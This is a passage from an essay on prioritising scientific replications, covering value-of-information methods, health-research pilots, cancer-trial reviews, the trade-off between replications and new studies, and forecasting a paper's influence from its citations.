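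The number of years is often a guess. The 2005 study assumed 15 years for drugs that prevent strokes and heart attacks, but aspirin has been in use for longer, and a slow-release version was already replacing one form of another drug. Scaling also adds nothing to the value of a study that cannot change the decision, because its value per person is zero.

Fenwick and her co-authors add a complication for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as those involving new buildings. If the ministry can withdraw the policy later, it should adopt now and replicate at the same time. If it can't, it has to choose between adopting now, with an expected payoff of 36, and waiting for the result. Suppose the payoffs are spread evenly over ten years, with no discounting. Waiting two years leaves 80% of 52.8, or 42.2, so the ministry should wait. If the replication takes four years, waiting leaves only 31.7,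 so the ministry should adopt at once, and the replication has no value for its decision.

### Spending a fixed budget

Fenwick and colleagues describe ranking proposals by expected return, meaning value minus cost. That identifies which studies are worth doing, but it can mislead a funder that cannot afford all of them. Suppose that a funder has 20 to spend and four candidates that bear on separate decisions, with B as the ministry's replication:

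| Replication | EVSI | Cost | Net benefit | EVSI per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.0 | 20 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 16.8 | 8 | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| C | 15.0 | 6 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| D | 12.0 | 6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

A has the highest net benefit, but it would use up the whole budget of 20 for an EVSI of 30. B, C and D together cost the same and have an EVSI of 43.8. With a fixed budget, the funder should therefore rank studies by EVSI per unit of cost and work down the list until the money runs out. This rule can go wrong when a few large studies take up most of the budget. With a budget of only 8, a funder following it would pick C and leave 2 unspent, though B would have been slightly better. If the list is short, the funder can compare all the affordable combinations instead.

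The sums also depend on the values being additive, which they may not be if two claims support the same policy. If one replication leads to the policy being dropped, the other can no longer change the decision. Claxton and his co-authors had the same problem with groups of patients, because evidence about one group is often relevant to another, and adding the separate values then overstates the total.

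In slides on *Value of information analysis* for PCORI, an American funder of medical research, Claxton warns against comparing the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) with a study's cost when the benefits and costs fall on different budgets. The National Health Service gains from better treatment decisions, but the money for trials comes from a research budget that is already too small for all the worthwhile studies. Funding a study because its EVPI exceeds its cost may therefore displace a better one.

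### Two British pilots

Claxton and his colleagues tried the method with two British health bodies in the early 2000s. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) analysed four topics that the NHS's health technology research programme was considering, including manual therapy for asthma and screening for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. None met all the team's criteria for a suitable case, but the team finished each analysis within the programme's usual timetable. An analysis took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks.

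The 2005 study was done for NICE, which advises the NHS in England and Wales on which treatments to use. It covered six topics, most of which already had a suitable economic model, and the results were ready about five weeks after the project was approved. EVPI ranged from £2.8 million for a new method of cervical screening to roughly £860 million for drugs that prevent further strokes. The authors concluded that more research on the screening method, which earlier advice had recommended, should not be a priority.

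The team also calculated the value of perfect information about individual inputs to each model. For influenza drugs, perfect information about everything was worth £66.7 million. Most of that, £44.3 million, came from uncertainty about how much influenza lowers a patient's quality of life. Perfect information about the effect of oseltamivir on symptoms was worth only £0.43 million, and further trials of zanamivir were worth nothing. A funder checking the evidence behind the policy would therefore have done better to check the quality-of-life estimate than to repeat the drug trials, which would have been the natural choice.

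These results depend heavily on how the analyst builds the model. When the team assumed that quality of life depended only on how long the illness lasted, the value of influenza research fell substantially. In the eye-disease model, the EVPI for one group of patients ranged from £6.3 million to £30.5 million depending on how the team assumed self-testing would affect visits to a specialist, although the best screening policy stayed the same. A model can be good enough for choosing a treatment but too rough for deciding how much to spend on research.

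Claxton and Sculpher (2006) discuss both pilots in *Using Value of Information Analysis to Prioritise Health Research*. They observe that health systems increasingly use explicit analysis to decide which treatments to adopt but choose research far less formally, although they could use much the same models. The committees in the pilots found the results interesting, but the results did not change any decisions. Claxton later described the method as an appealing but unfamiliar solution for decision makers who did not think they had a problem.

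### An American trial of the method

In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (2018), Carlson, Kim and colleagues estimated the value of nine trials proposed to SWOG, a large American network that runs cancer trials. SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, then scored it again after seeing the estimate.

| Proposed trial | Estimated value ($ billion) | Score before | Score after |
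|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown primary cancer | 16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Breast (276 patients) | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Bladder | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Pancreatic | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast (60 patients) | −0.033 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast (1,000 patients) | −0.067 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal (86 patients) | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal (102 patients) | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

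Eight of the nine scores changed after the committee saw the value-of-information estimates. The bladder trial moved from the middle of the list to joint first, and the gastric trial dropped from joint second to seventh. But the committee did not reverse any approval or rejection. The trial with by far the highest estimate had the worst score both before and after the committee saw the estimates, and the size of an estimate did not predict how much a score changed.

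Carlson and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the rankings before and after (p = 0.03). But their test detects an overall shift in scores, and seven of the eight changes were for the worse. If every score had worsened by the same amount, the test could have been significant even though the ranking stayed the same. The study also had no comparison group that discussed and rescored proposals without seeing the estimates, so some of the changes may have had other causes.

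The negative estimates look odd because a decision-maker can always ignore a result, so EVSI cannot fall below zero. Carlson and colleagues trace them mainly to expensive drugs, whose expected benefits, valued at $150,000 per year of healthy life, were worth less than the drugs cost. Presumably doctors would prescribe such a drug after a successful trial whatever its price, so the trial would lead to spending that the model counts as a loss. Investigators complained that they were being punished for prices they did not set. The team responded with a second estimate that left out treatment costs, and it was positive for all nine trials. The team also added per-patient figures after investigators objected that population totals put rare cancers at a disadvantage.

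*Optimizing cancer clinical trials research investment decisions in the United States*, another exercise with nine SWOG trial concepts, compared the expected return of each trial with the risk that it would recruit fewer than half of the patients it needed. Replication funders face the same risk and can easily make a rough allowance for it. If a replication has an EVSI of 16.8 but only a 50% chance of being completed, and an incomplete study provides no information, the funder should count its EVSI as 8.4.

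### Why few funders use it

Journals publish more and more value-of-information analyses, but Fenwick and colleagues find that decision-makers still make little use of them. Many people regard the method as complex, slow to compute and hard to interpret, and suspect that the models leave out important uncertainties. Few analysts are trained to carry it out. Reviewers also have deadlines to meet, so the SWOG team first built a simplified model that it could fill in quickly for each proposal.

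Carlson and colleagues consider the barriers more cultural than technical. After the trial, five of the 12 committee members surveyed supported making the estimates a regular part of the review, five were neutral and two disagreed. NICE also faces an institutional barrier because it can recommend research but not commission it. According to Claxton, those who do commission research often take little notice of what NICE needs to know.

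But some of the reluctance seems reasonable. SWOG's clinical experts had trouble estimating how likely a treatment was to work, and the rest of the analysis depends on that estimate. The researchers had to either survey whole disease committees, so as not to rely on a trial's hopeful proposers, or use the success rate of past trials. The result of the analysis also depends on how strong the evidence must be before people change their behaviour. Claxton re-examined CRASH, a trial of steroids for head injuries that enrolled about 10,000 patients, and found that a smaller trial would have reported sooner and saved more lives. But a larger trial was better if doctors would change their practice only after a result with p < 0.01.

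The biggest obstacle for a replication funder may be the number of candidate findings. At six weeks each, full analyses of 2,000 findings would take one researcher more than 200 years. Value-of-information analysis is therefore practical only for a shortlist, or for a single expensive replication that a known decision depends on.

### Claims with no single decision attached

Most scientific claims don't inform a specific policy decision. A finding about how memory works may influence hundreds of later studies, but nobody can list the options and payoffs that an EVSI calculation needs. Hardwicke, Tessler and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian decision-making framework for replication*, propose choosing replications by how much we would expect to learn from them. As Isager and colleagues describe the proposal, it accounts for imprecise data and for suspicions that the original researchers reported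 their results selectively. It also rules out replicating a study whose design cannot distinguish between the competing hypotheses. Selectors could then combine the expected information with the value of the topic.

A common way to measure information is by the expected fall in entropy, which for a claim with probability P is

$$H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when a claim is as likely to be true as false, and 0 when we are certain either way. The ministry's replication with 90% power would reduce entropy by an average of 0.59 bits if the claim initially had a 60% chance of being true, and by 0.13 bits if it had a 95% chance. The average reduction is larger for a better study, as EVSI is, but it stays positive at 95%, where EVSI is zero because the result could not change the ministry's decision.

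Whether that is a fault depends on who else uses the claim. Suppose a laboratory is planning a project that gains 100 if the claim is true and loses 400 if it is false. It should go ahead only if the claim has at least an 80% chance of being true. At 95% it would start the project, but a failed replication would lower the probability to 67%, and the laboratory would drop the project. The replication therefore has an EVSI of 9.5 for the laboratory, although it is worth nothing to the ministry. A basic finding may have many such users, each with a different break-even point, and almost any change in its probability will matter to some of them. Information gain is then a reasonable substitute for EVSI, which nobody can calculate in such a case.

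Entropy is only a rough substitute for the expected value of sample information (EVSI), because each measure of information assumes something about the people who use the finding. Suppose that their break-even points, the probabilities at which acting on the finding becomes worthwhile, are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that the gain from being right plus the loss from being wrong is the same for everyone. The total EVSI is then proportional to the expected fall in P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the finding is true. By that measure, the replication is worth about 13 times as much when P is 60% as when it is 95%, compared with only 4.5 times as much by entropy. A funder's choice between a doubtful minor claim and a fairly secure major one could therefore depend on which measure they use.

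Genetics is an easier case because the candidate genes all affect the same outcome, so researchers can use effect size as a common measure of importance. Someone comparing a memory experiment with a voting study cannot do this. Karvanen and Sillanpää (2016), in *Prioritizing covariates in the planning of future studies in the meta-analytic framework*, consider which genes to study again after large surveys have linked them to a trait, in this case the level of a protein in the blood. They set aside genes with convincing evidence of an effect, or convincing evidence that any effect is too small to matter, and would study the rest again.

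The method of ranking matters even here. Karvanen and Sillanpää compare seven criteria, including the expected change in the p-value and an entropy-like measure. The p-value criterion dismisses any gene whose estimated effect is below the smallest effect that would matter, even if the estimate comes from a sample too small to justify ruling the gene out. Their analysis also shows that a single study can reduce uncertainty only to a limited extent if true effects differ between settings. If the variance between settings is as large as the variance of our current estimate of the average effect, one enormous replication in a single setting can at best halve the variance of that estimate. Several smaller replications in different settings could reduce it further.

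Karvanen and Sillanpää do not include costs directly, and information gain has no natural monetary value. A funder can rank replications by bits of information gained per pound, or by bits multiplied by a score for the topic's importance, and fund them in order until the budget runs out. But it cannot tell from this ranking whether the last replication it funded was worth the money, or whether the budget should have been larger.

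## Is a replication worth more than a new study?

Money spent on replications could also pay for new research. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) can compare the two only where both bear on a known decision, but the example of the 64% finding gives a rough idea of the trade-off. In that example, 10% of hypotheses are true, and studies have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Ten new studies therefore yield an average of 0.8 true positive findings and 0.45 false ones. Suppose a funder replicates every positive finding with 90% power, each at the cost of a new study. These replications, 1.25 on average, add 12.5% to the budget. They confirm an average of 0.72 true findings and 0.02 false ones, so about 97% of the confirmed findings are true.

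If the funder spent the extra 12.5% on new studies instead, it would have 0.9 true findings and 0.51 false ones. Replicating removes nearly all the false findings but leaves 0.18 fewer true ones. The funder misses 0.1 that new studies would have discovered, and loses 0.08 because one true finding in ten fails its replication.

### How much harm must a false finding do?

Suppose that people act on every finding the funder has not discarded. They gain 1 from each true finding and lose some amount from each false one. Replication is then the better use of the extra money if that loss is more than 0.37, or 37% of the gain from a true finding. This table shows how the break-even loss changes with the base rate and the cost of a replication:

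| True hypotheses | Replication costs a quarter of a new study | Same cost | Five times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 6.1 | 11.6 |

The value of a replication depends more on the base rate, the share of hypotheses that are true, than on the harm a false finding does. If half of all hypotheses are true, 94% of positive findings are true before replication, and a new study has a 40% chance of producing another true one. Replication is then worthwhile only if false findings do a lot of harm. At a base rate of 1%, most positive findings are false, and replicating them is worthwhile even if false findings do little harm. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, give the search for effective drugs as an example of a field where true effects are rare.

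The calculation leaves out some benefits of replication. Feldman mentions that replicators also catch errors, improve measures and clarify theories. The calculation also assumes that people act on every positive finding, although many findings attract hardly any attention.

### Replicating before or after publication

*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) simulated a scientific community in which some findings interest people more than others. Each cell in a grid of 100 paired an experimental treatment with an outcome, and 9% of the cells held a real effect. In each of 1,000 runs, simulated researchers carried out 100 studies on randomly chosen cells, with statistical power of either 80% or 50%.

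Lewandowsky and Oberauer compared two policies. Under the first, researchers replicated every significant result and published only those that held up. Under the second, researchers published every significant result straight away, and the community replicated only the interesting ones. To determine which findings were interesting, Lewandowsky and Oberauer gave each a random citation count based on data from 1,665 psychology articles from 2014. A finding with 23 citations, the 90th percentile, had a 50% chance of counting as interesting.

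With 80% power, 100 studies produce about 12 significant results. The first policy replicates all of them, and the second replicates only the few that people care about. The two policies confirmed about the same number of true and interesting findings, but replicating everything first took about ten more studies, or roughly 10% of the total effort.

The gap was larger when researchers had a good theory to guide them towards real effects, because they then had more positive results to replicate. With the best theory, replicating everything took nearly 40% more studies. It took at least 50% more when researchers also replicated studies that found strong evidence of no effect. Raising the false-positive rate to 20%, to imitate researchers who try several analyses and report the best one, let more false findings through but did not change the gap in the number of studies needed.

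Publishing unreplicated findings makes more work for editors and reviewers. Lewandowsky and Oberauer estimate the extra work at 188 hours for the 12 papers, and doubt that ten replications would take less time.

More seriously, the simulation does not count the harm done by false findings that nobody replicates. At 80% power, four or five of the 12 published findings are false, and most of those remain in the literature untested. The authors accept that journalists and other researchers may believe them, and consider this especially dangerous for clinical trials. They propose that journals publish new findings provisionally, with a ban on citation and media coverage for perhaps a year. If a replication succeeded, the journal would publish a permanent version with the replicators as co-authors. If it failed, the journal would withdraw the paper. If nobody tried, the paper would become permanent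 with a note that no replication had been attempted. However, if nobody may cite a new finding, replicators cannot use citations to judge which findings people consider interesting, and would need another way to choose.

### The return on biomedical replications

IFP, an American think tank, estimated in *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025) how much research money a replication saves by stopping other scientists from building on a false finding. A typical biomedical paper receives about 50 citations in 15 years, and IFP gives it an 11% chance of being unreliable. IFP assumes that a failed replication eventually cuts later citations by about 35%, and that the paper seriously influenced only a small share of the studies that cite it. Replicating the paper three years after publication costs about $75,000, a quarter of the cost of a new paper. On these assumptions, the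 replication saves about $12,000, or 16 cents per dollar spent, so the money would do more good in new research.

The return is much higher for influential and doubtful papers. Replicating a paper with 200 expected citations and a 20% chance of being unreliable returns $1.36 per dollar. With 600 citations and a one-in-three chance, the return is $7.77. Replicating the 200-citation paper after six years instead of three would return only about 71 cents per dollar. IFP concludes that replicating about 7% of the papers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would be worthwhile, at a cost of about 1.4% of the agency's budget. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had suggested spending at least 20% on replication.

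These figures depend heavily on two uncertain inputs. The 11% comes from 110 reports on reproductions and robustness checks. Such checks would miss many findings that new data would overturn, so the 11% may be too low. The 35% may be too high. IFP calls the evidence on citations mixed, and Lewandowsky and Oberauer cite a study in which failed replications did not seem to reduce citations. If scientists ignored failed replications, the return in IFP's model would be zero. But IFP counts only wasted research, so the return would be higher for a finding that could also harm patients.

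### Do failures tell us more than successes?

In IFP's calculation, a replication saves money only when it fails. But some critics of replication argue that failed replications add nothing to cumulative knowledge, because a mistake by the replicators can always cause a failure. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (2015), McElreath and Smaldino built a mathematical model that addresses this dispute.

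In the model, every published hypothesis has a tally, which is its published positive results minus its published negative ones. At each step, researchers either test a new hypothesis or replicate a published one chosen at random. The tallies of true hypotheses tend to rise, and those of false ones tend to fall. With the same base rate, power and false-positive rate as in the ten-study example, most hypotheses with a tally of two are true. In a more pessimistic scenario, one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, power is 60%, the false-positive rate is 10%, and journals publish few negative results. Most hypotheses are then true only at tallies of five or more.

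More replication hardly changes how likely a hypothesis with a given tally is to be true, but it helps more hypotheses reach high tallies. Focusing replications on hypotheses with low positive tallies also raises the tallies of more true hypotheses.

McElreath and Smaldino find that publishing a failed replication is typically more informative than publishing a successful one. When true hypotheses are rare, most new positive findings are false. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, replications fail for 95% of false findings and 20% of true ones. Published failures therefore remove mostly false findings from the group with a tally of one, meaning one more published positive result than negative. They prove that when the base rate is low and replication is uncommon, hiding failures makes the findings in this group less reliable whenever the false-positive rate is below 50%. Hiding some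 successes can make the group more reliable because more true findings stay in it, but fewer true findings then reach higher tallies.

That result is about the literature as a whole. For a single claim, the less likely outcome of a replication changes our belief more. A claim with a 64% chance of being true will pass a replication with 90% power about 59% of the time. A failure would lower the claim's probability by 48 percentage points, and a success would raise it by 33. If the claim started at 30%, a success would raise it by 59 points and a failure would lower it by only 26.

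Low power also makes a replication more likely to fail than to succeed. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates that when a finding in experimental economics has a p-value of 0.05, a replication of the same size has only a one-in-four chance of success. A success would cut the probability that the true effect is close to zero from 16% to 2%, but a failure would raise it only to 21%. A funder that pays for such a small replication will therefore probably learn little.

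In McElreath and Smaldino's model, the base rate and the false-positive rate most affect how reliable research is. Money spent on better theories or on registering analysis plans may therefore do more good than a replication or another study of the usual kind. In the ten-study example, doubling the base rate to 20% would raise the share of positive findings that are true from 64% to 80% without any replications.

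### Testing a claim by extending it

Susan Goldin-Meadow, a psychologist, wrote in 2016 that testing a hypothesis on a second sample is too costly in large field studies or with participants who are hard to find. A reader of Lakens's blog replied that the same researchers usually find money and participants for their next study. The objection therefore seems to be mainly that researchers would rather use those participants to study something new.

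The cost-benefit analysis that Coles and colleagues (2018) called for also applies to the choice between a direct replication and a conceptual one. According to Lakens, a co-author, that choice depends on how likely the claim is to be true. If many published findings are false, direct replications may be an efficient way to stop people from building on them. If theories usually make accurate predictions, researchers may learn more by extending a claim to a new method or setting.

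Suppose that a true claim has a 70% chance of also holding in a new setting, and that an extension testing it there has 90% power. If the claim initially has a 64% probability of being true, a successful extension raises that to 96%, compared with 97% after a successful direct replication, and also shows that the effect occurs somewhere new. But a failed extension lowers the probability only to 40%, compared with 16% after a failed direct replication, because a true claim may not hold in the new setting. An extension is therefore often the better choice for a claim that is already fairly secure. If the claim starts at 95%, a direct replication will succeed 86% of the time, and we will learn little from the success.

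That comparison assumes researchers publish their failures. IFP notes that students and junior researchers who cannot recreate a famous result often assume they made a mistake and move on without telling anyone, so published extensions may be mostly the ones that worked. Lewandowsky and Oberauer cite evidence that effects first reported alongside conceptual replications were no more likely to pass an independent replication than effects reported alone. This is a strong reason not to rely on extensions to catch false findings.

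Defenders of conceptual replication answer that direct replications can also fail because of small, unnoticed differences in setting. *Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology and Its Association With Effect Size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) examined 68 meta-analyses from projects in which many laboratories ran the same study. In 71% of them, the results did not vary significantly more between laboratories than expected by chance. Small differences in setting are therefore probably not a common reason for failure, although the tests may have missed some real variation.

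Experts are divided on which kind of replication is more informative. In Lewandowsky and Oberauer's survey of 102 people at a symposium on replicability, about a third favoured direct replications, 28% favoured conceptual ones, and 39% rated the two equally. In *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences*, Sikorski and Andreoletti (2023) argue that replications always add to knowledge. Even if they are right, a replication can still be a worse use of money than a new study.

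### When pooling replications makes an estimate worse

Replicators often want to know how large an effect is as well as whether it exists. In *The Replication Paradox*, Nuijten describes a survey that asked students and researchers how to get the most accurate estimate from two published studies of different sizes. In almost every case, nearly all of them said to combine the two. Her 2015 paper with van Assen and two others, also titled *The replication paradox*, shows that combining studies can make the estimate worse if journals publish only significant results.

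Suppose that the true effect is 10 points, the original study has 80% power, and journals publish only significant results. Low estimates are less likely to be significant, so the average published estimate is about 11.3. A replication with a quarter of the participants has only 29% power. It reaches significance only if its estimate is well above 10, so its average published estimate is about 18.5. Combining the two published estimates, weighted by sample size, gives an average of about 12.7, which is further from the truth than the original alone.

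The problem disappears if journals publish the small replication whatever it finds. The replication's average estimate is then 10, and the combined estimate is 11. A replication with four times as many participants as the original would bring the combined estimate down to about 10.3 even if journals published only significant results. Nuijten recommends both publishing studies regardless of the result and running them with high power. Brian Nosek, quoted in Retraction Watch's *The replication paradox* (2015), agrees with the analysis but blames publication bias, not replication.

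A reader commenting on that article wondered whether journals might prefer failed replications, which would reverse the bias, since "important study is probably false" makes a better headline. Another commenter replied that many replications are never labeled as replications because researchers include them in papers that report several studies, where significant results are suspiciously common. Kvarven and colleagues (2019) compared pooled estimates from the published literature with the results of large multi-laboratory replications and found significant differences in 12 of 15 cases.

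McElreath and Smaldino see little harm in leaving new negative findings unpublished, but their model covers only whether hypotheses are true, not how large effects are. De Winter and Happee concluded from a simulation that selective publishing gives more accurate pooled estimates than publishing everything. Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014) argue the opposite in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*. Both lines of research support publishing failed replications, because hiding them makes false claims harder to identify and inflates estimates of true effects. A funder can avoid both problems by requiring, before any data are collected, that replicators publish whatever they find.

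## Can a finding's influence be estimated before it is cited?

RVCn multiplies by citations per year, so every uncited paper scores zero. A trial with 40 patients would score zero in the month it came out, even if several hospitals were about to change a treatment because of it. Yet a replication could do the most good then, because it can only improve decisions that people have not yet made. In IFP's model, the return on replicating a biomedical paper roughly halves if the funder waits six years instead of three. A funder that wants to check claims early therefore has to forecast how much people will rely on them.

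The formula divides citations by age plus one, which in effect gives each paper an extra year without citations. A funder could easily fix part of the problem by crediting that year with the average citation rate for the journal or field. If the average is five citations a year, a new paper starts at 5 instead of 0, and a three-year-old paper with 40 citations scores 11.25 instead of 10. But all new papers in the same journal then get the same score, so the funder still has to choose among them.

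### Forecasting from early citations

The best-known forecasting model comes from Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*. It combines three ideas: researchers are more likely to cite a paper that others already cite, a paper's novelty fades with time, and some papers appeal to researchers more than others. Together these give the number of citations a paper has collected by time t:

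$$c(t) = m\left[e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right]$$

Here m is the average number of references in a paper, which the authors set to 30, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The other three quantities differ from paper to paper. Relative fitness, λ, measures the paper's appeal and alone determines its lifetime citation total, m(e^λ − 1). Immediacy, μ, determines how soon the citations arrive, and longevity, σ, determines how long they keep coming. The forecaster estimates all three by fitting the curve to the paper's first years of citations and then extends the curve into the future.

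Two invented papers, both with a longevity of 1, show why the shape of the curve matters:

| Paper | Fitness | Typical time to impact | Citations after 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 years | 19 | 38 | 52 |
| B | 2 | 6.3 years | 9 | 38 | 192 |

After five years, RVCn is the same for both papers, even though A will receive fewer than 15 more citations and B more than 150. Isager and colleagues acknowledge that a past average predicts badly when the citation rate is changing, and they recommend more sophisticated forecasts to anyone able to make them.

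Wang and colleagues tested the model on physics papers from the 1960s. They fitted it to each paper's first five years of citations and forecast a range for its total after 30 years. 6.5% of papers fell outside their range, close to the roughly 5% expected for a range of two standard deviations either way. The model's uncertainty estimates were therefore about right, though the ranges may have been wide. Three older models did much worse, each underestimating the citations of more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

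### Slow starters

The model is least reliable for the papers a funder would most like to identify. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years and sorted them into four classes by the shape of their citation curves. The 374 papers in the slowest class received, on average, only 7% of their citations in the first two years, and their citation counts at that point looked much like those of the other papers. But about 60% of them ended up among the most cited tenth of the sample, making up nearly half of that tenth.

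Even with ten years of citation data, the model's forecasts for the slow class were off by about 40% on average at 50 years. Reia and Fontanari conclude that citation counts are essentially worthless for evaluating papers, which seems too harsh for choosing replications. Citation counts often differ tenfold or more between papers, so forecasts with a 40% error can still rank many of them correctly, and few funders need to look 50 years ahead. The need for ten years of data is a bigger problem, because by then many people may have built on a false claim.

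Some old papers attract new attention for reasons that no early citation record could reveal. Wang and colleagues mention old superconductivity papers that gained new citations after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. The work of the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi on random graphs became famous four decades after it was published, because of network science.

But revivals of completely ignored work seem to be rare. Lewandowsky and Oberauer report that nearly 40% of psychology articles get five or fewer citations in three years, and that very few articles become highly cited late. The physics results don't contradict this, because Reia and Fontanari included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years. A funder can probably ignore a paper that is still uncited after five years, but five months without a citation is a much weaker reason to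 ignore one.

### Forecasting on the day of publication

At publication, a forecaster knows a paper's journal, authors, topic and text, but has no citation history. The journal is a weak guide to future citations. According to Wang and colleagues, papers from the same journal can have anywhere from one citation to thousands a decade later. They also found that papers of equal fitness in *Cell* and in a less prominent physics journal had similar citation totals after 20 years, although the *Cell* papers gained citations faster at first. This similarity is partly a result of the method, because the researchers estimate fitness from citations.

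Average citation rates also differ widely between journals. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) reports that in 2016, papers in *Nature* averaged about 44 citations a year, while those in three leading psychology journals averaged between 3 and 6. If a funder used these averages as starting values in RVCn, a new psychology-journal paper would need a sample less than one-fiftieth the size of a *Nature* paper's to rank above it.

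Heavily cited papers are so rare that even a good predictor would often pick the wrong ones. Only 1.3% of psychology articles pass 50 citations in three years. If a predictor picked new papers that were ten times as likely as average to pass that mark, 87% of them would still fall short.

A language model can read the full text of a new paper and estimate its future citations, but the estimates are hard to test. If the model's training data include text written after the paper appeared, they may include news reports about the paper or later articles that cite it. The model could then recall the paper's fame instead of predicting it, a problem known as leakage. Splitting papers from the same years at random into a training set and a test set causes a subtler form of leakage. A model that learns from half of the early papers on COVID-19 that the topic drew huge numbers of citations will do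 well on the other half, but that information did not exist when the papers were published.

A clean test uses only papers published after the model's training data end, so researchers have to wait for the citations. A three-year forecast for papers published in early 2026 cannot be scored until 2029, when the model will be long out of date. Researchers can avoid the wait by training a model only on text from before some past date and testing it on the papers that followed. A high score on a test without such a cut-off is weak evidence that the model can forecast the influence of new papers.

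### Comparing fields

Forecasts are also harder to compare when the candidates come from different fields. Oncology had almost four times as many articles as dermatology in Web of Science in 2021, so its papers have more potential citers. The usual correction is to divide a paper's citations by its field's average. But Isager and colleagues point out that oncology may be larger because society values cancer research more, in which case the correction removes part of what the funder wants to measure. Fields are also hard to define. Citation habits vary between specialties within medicine, so the correction can still severely underestimate the influence of clinical research.

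A funder that sets a fixed sum for each field can avoid most of these difficulties by ranking papers only within fields. It has to decide how to divide the money between fields, but it can do so openly instead of letting citation habits determine the split.

### Do citations favour findings that fail?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared citations with replication results for 80 papers from three large projects, covering psychology, economics, and social science in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The yearly difference was about 16 citations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 to 27. The gap was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result is interesting, although they say they cannot establish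 the cause from their data.

In the press release, such papers "are cited 153 times more", which turns a difference of 153 citations into a ratio. The statistician Andrew Gelman criticises this in a 2024 blog post, also titled *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. He and Carol Ting, whose letter prompted the post, also object to calling a paper non-replicable because a single replication missed a significance threshold. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a measure without a threshold, the size of the replication effect relative to the original. Papers with larger relative effects had fewer citations, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.057).

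The pattern probably doesn't arise mainly because replicators picked famous papers that looked doubtful, as one reader of the post wondered. The projects drew on all the experimental papers that certain journals published in a given period. But the journals' own selection could have contributed. If they accept papers that are either very interesting or very solid, the interesting ones among them will be less solid on average, even if the two qualities are unrelated in research as a whole. Another reader suggested that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract attention, which could explain the pattern without any lapse by reviewers.

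The result may not hold elsewhere. The gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone, and Lewandowsky and Oberauer treat citations as unrelated to replicability. In systems biology, by contrast, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020 received about 30% more citations. However, that study concerned reproduction, and a model that reproduces perfectly can still be wrong about biology.

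The evidence on highly cited work is more reassuring in clinical research. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, Da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) looked for replications of 89 studies with more than 2,000 citations. They found suitable replications for only 24 of the studies. Of those 24, 20 (83%) had replicated, and the original effects were not noticeably exaggerated. In a similar study of papers from 1990 to 2003, John Ioannidis had found that 44% replicated and 24% remained unchallenged, so 58% of those tested had replicated.

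The two figures come from different methods, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The 83% is based on only 24 studies, so it is also uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Most of the replications were meta-analyses that usually included the original study, which makes agreement more likely. Da Costa and colleagues didn't examine less cited studies, so their results can't show whether citations are associated with reliability. But 81 of the 89 studies were randomised trials, and it is plausible that famous trials replicate more often than famous psychology experiments.

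Bekkers cites Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result against RVCn. He warns that if papers that are unlikely to replicate attract more citations, selecting by citations will produce replication failures for years to come. This is less of a drawback than he suggests for a funder that wants to settle claims, because such a funder is looking for claims that are both doubtful and widely used.

### Do researchers stop relying on failed findings?

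A forecast of influence is useful only if a replication can change that influence. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, the citation gap persisted after the failed replications became public, and only 12% of later citations acknowledged them. Von Hippel (2022) estimated that failed replications in psychology cut citations by 5% to 9%, not significantly different from zero. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 papers and found an average decline of 14% over 14 years, with the effect growing over time. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer) found that critical comments in the *American Economic Review* had no effect on citations of the papers they criticised.

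IFP assumed an eventual cut of 35%. If the true figure were 14%, its estimated return on replicating a paper with 200 expected citations and a 20% chance of being unreliable would fall from $1.36 to about 54 cents per dollar. But some of the continuing citations may be harmless, since a researcher can mention a failed finding in an introduction without building on it.

### Reliance that citations miss

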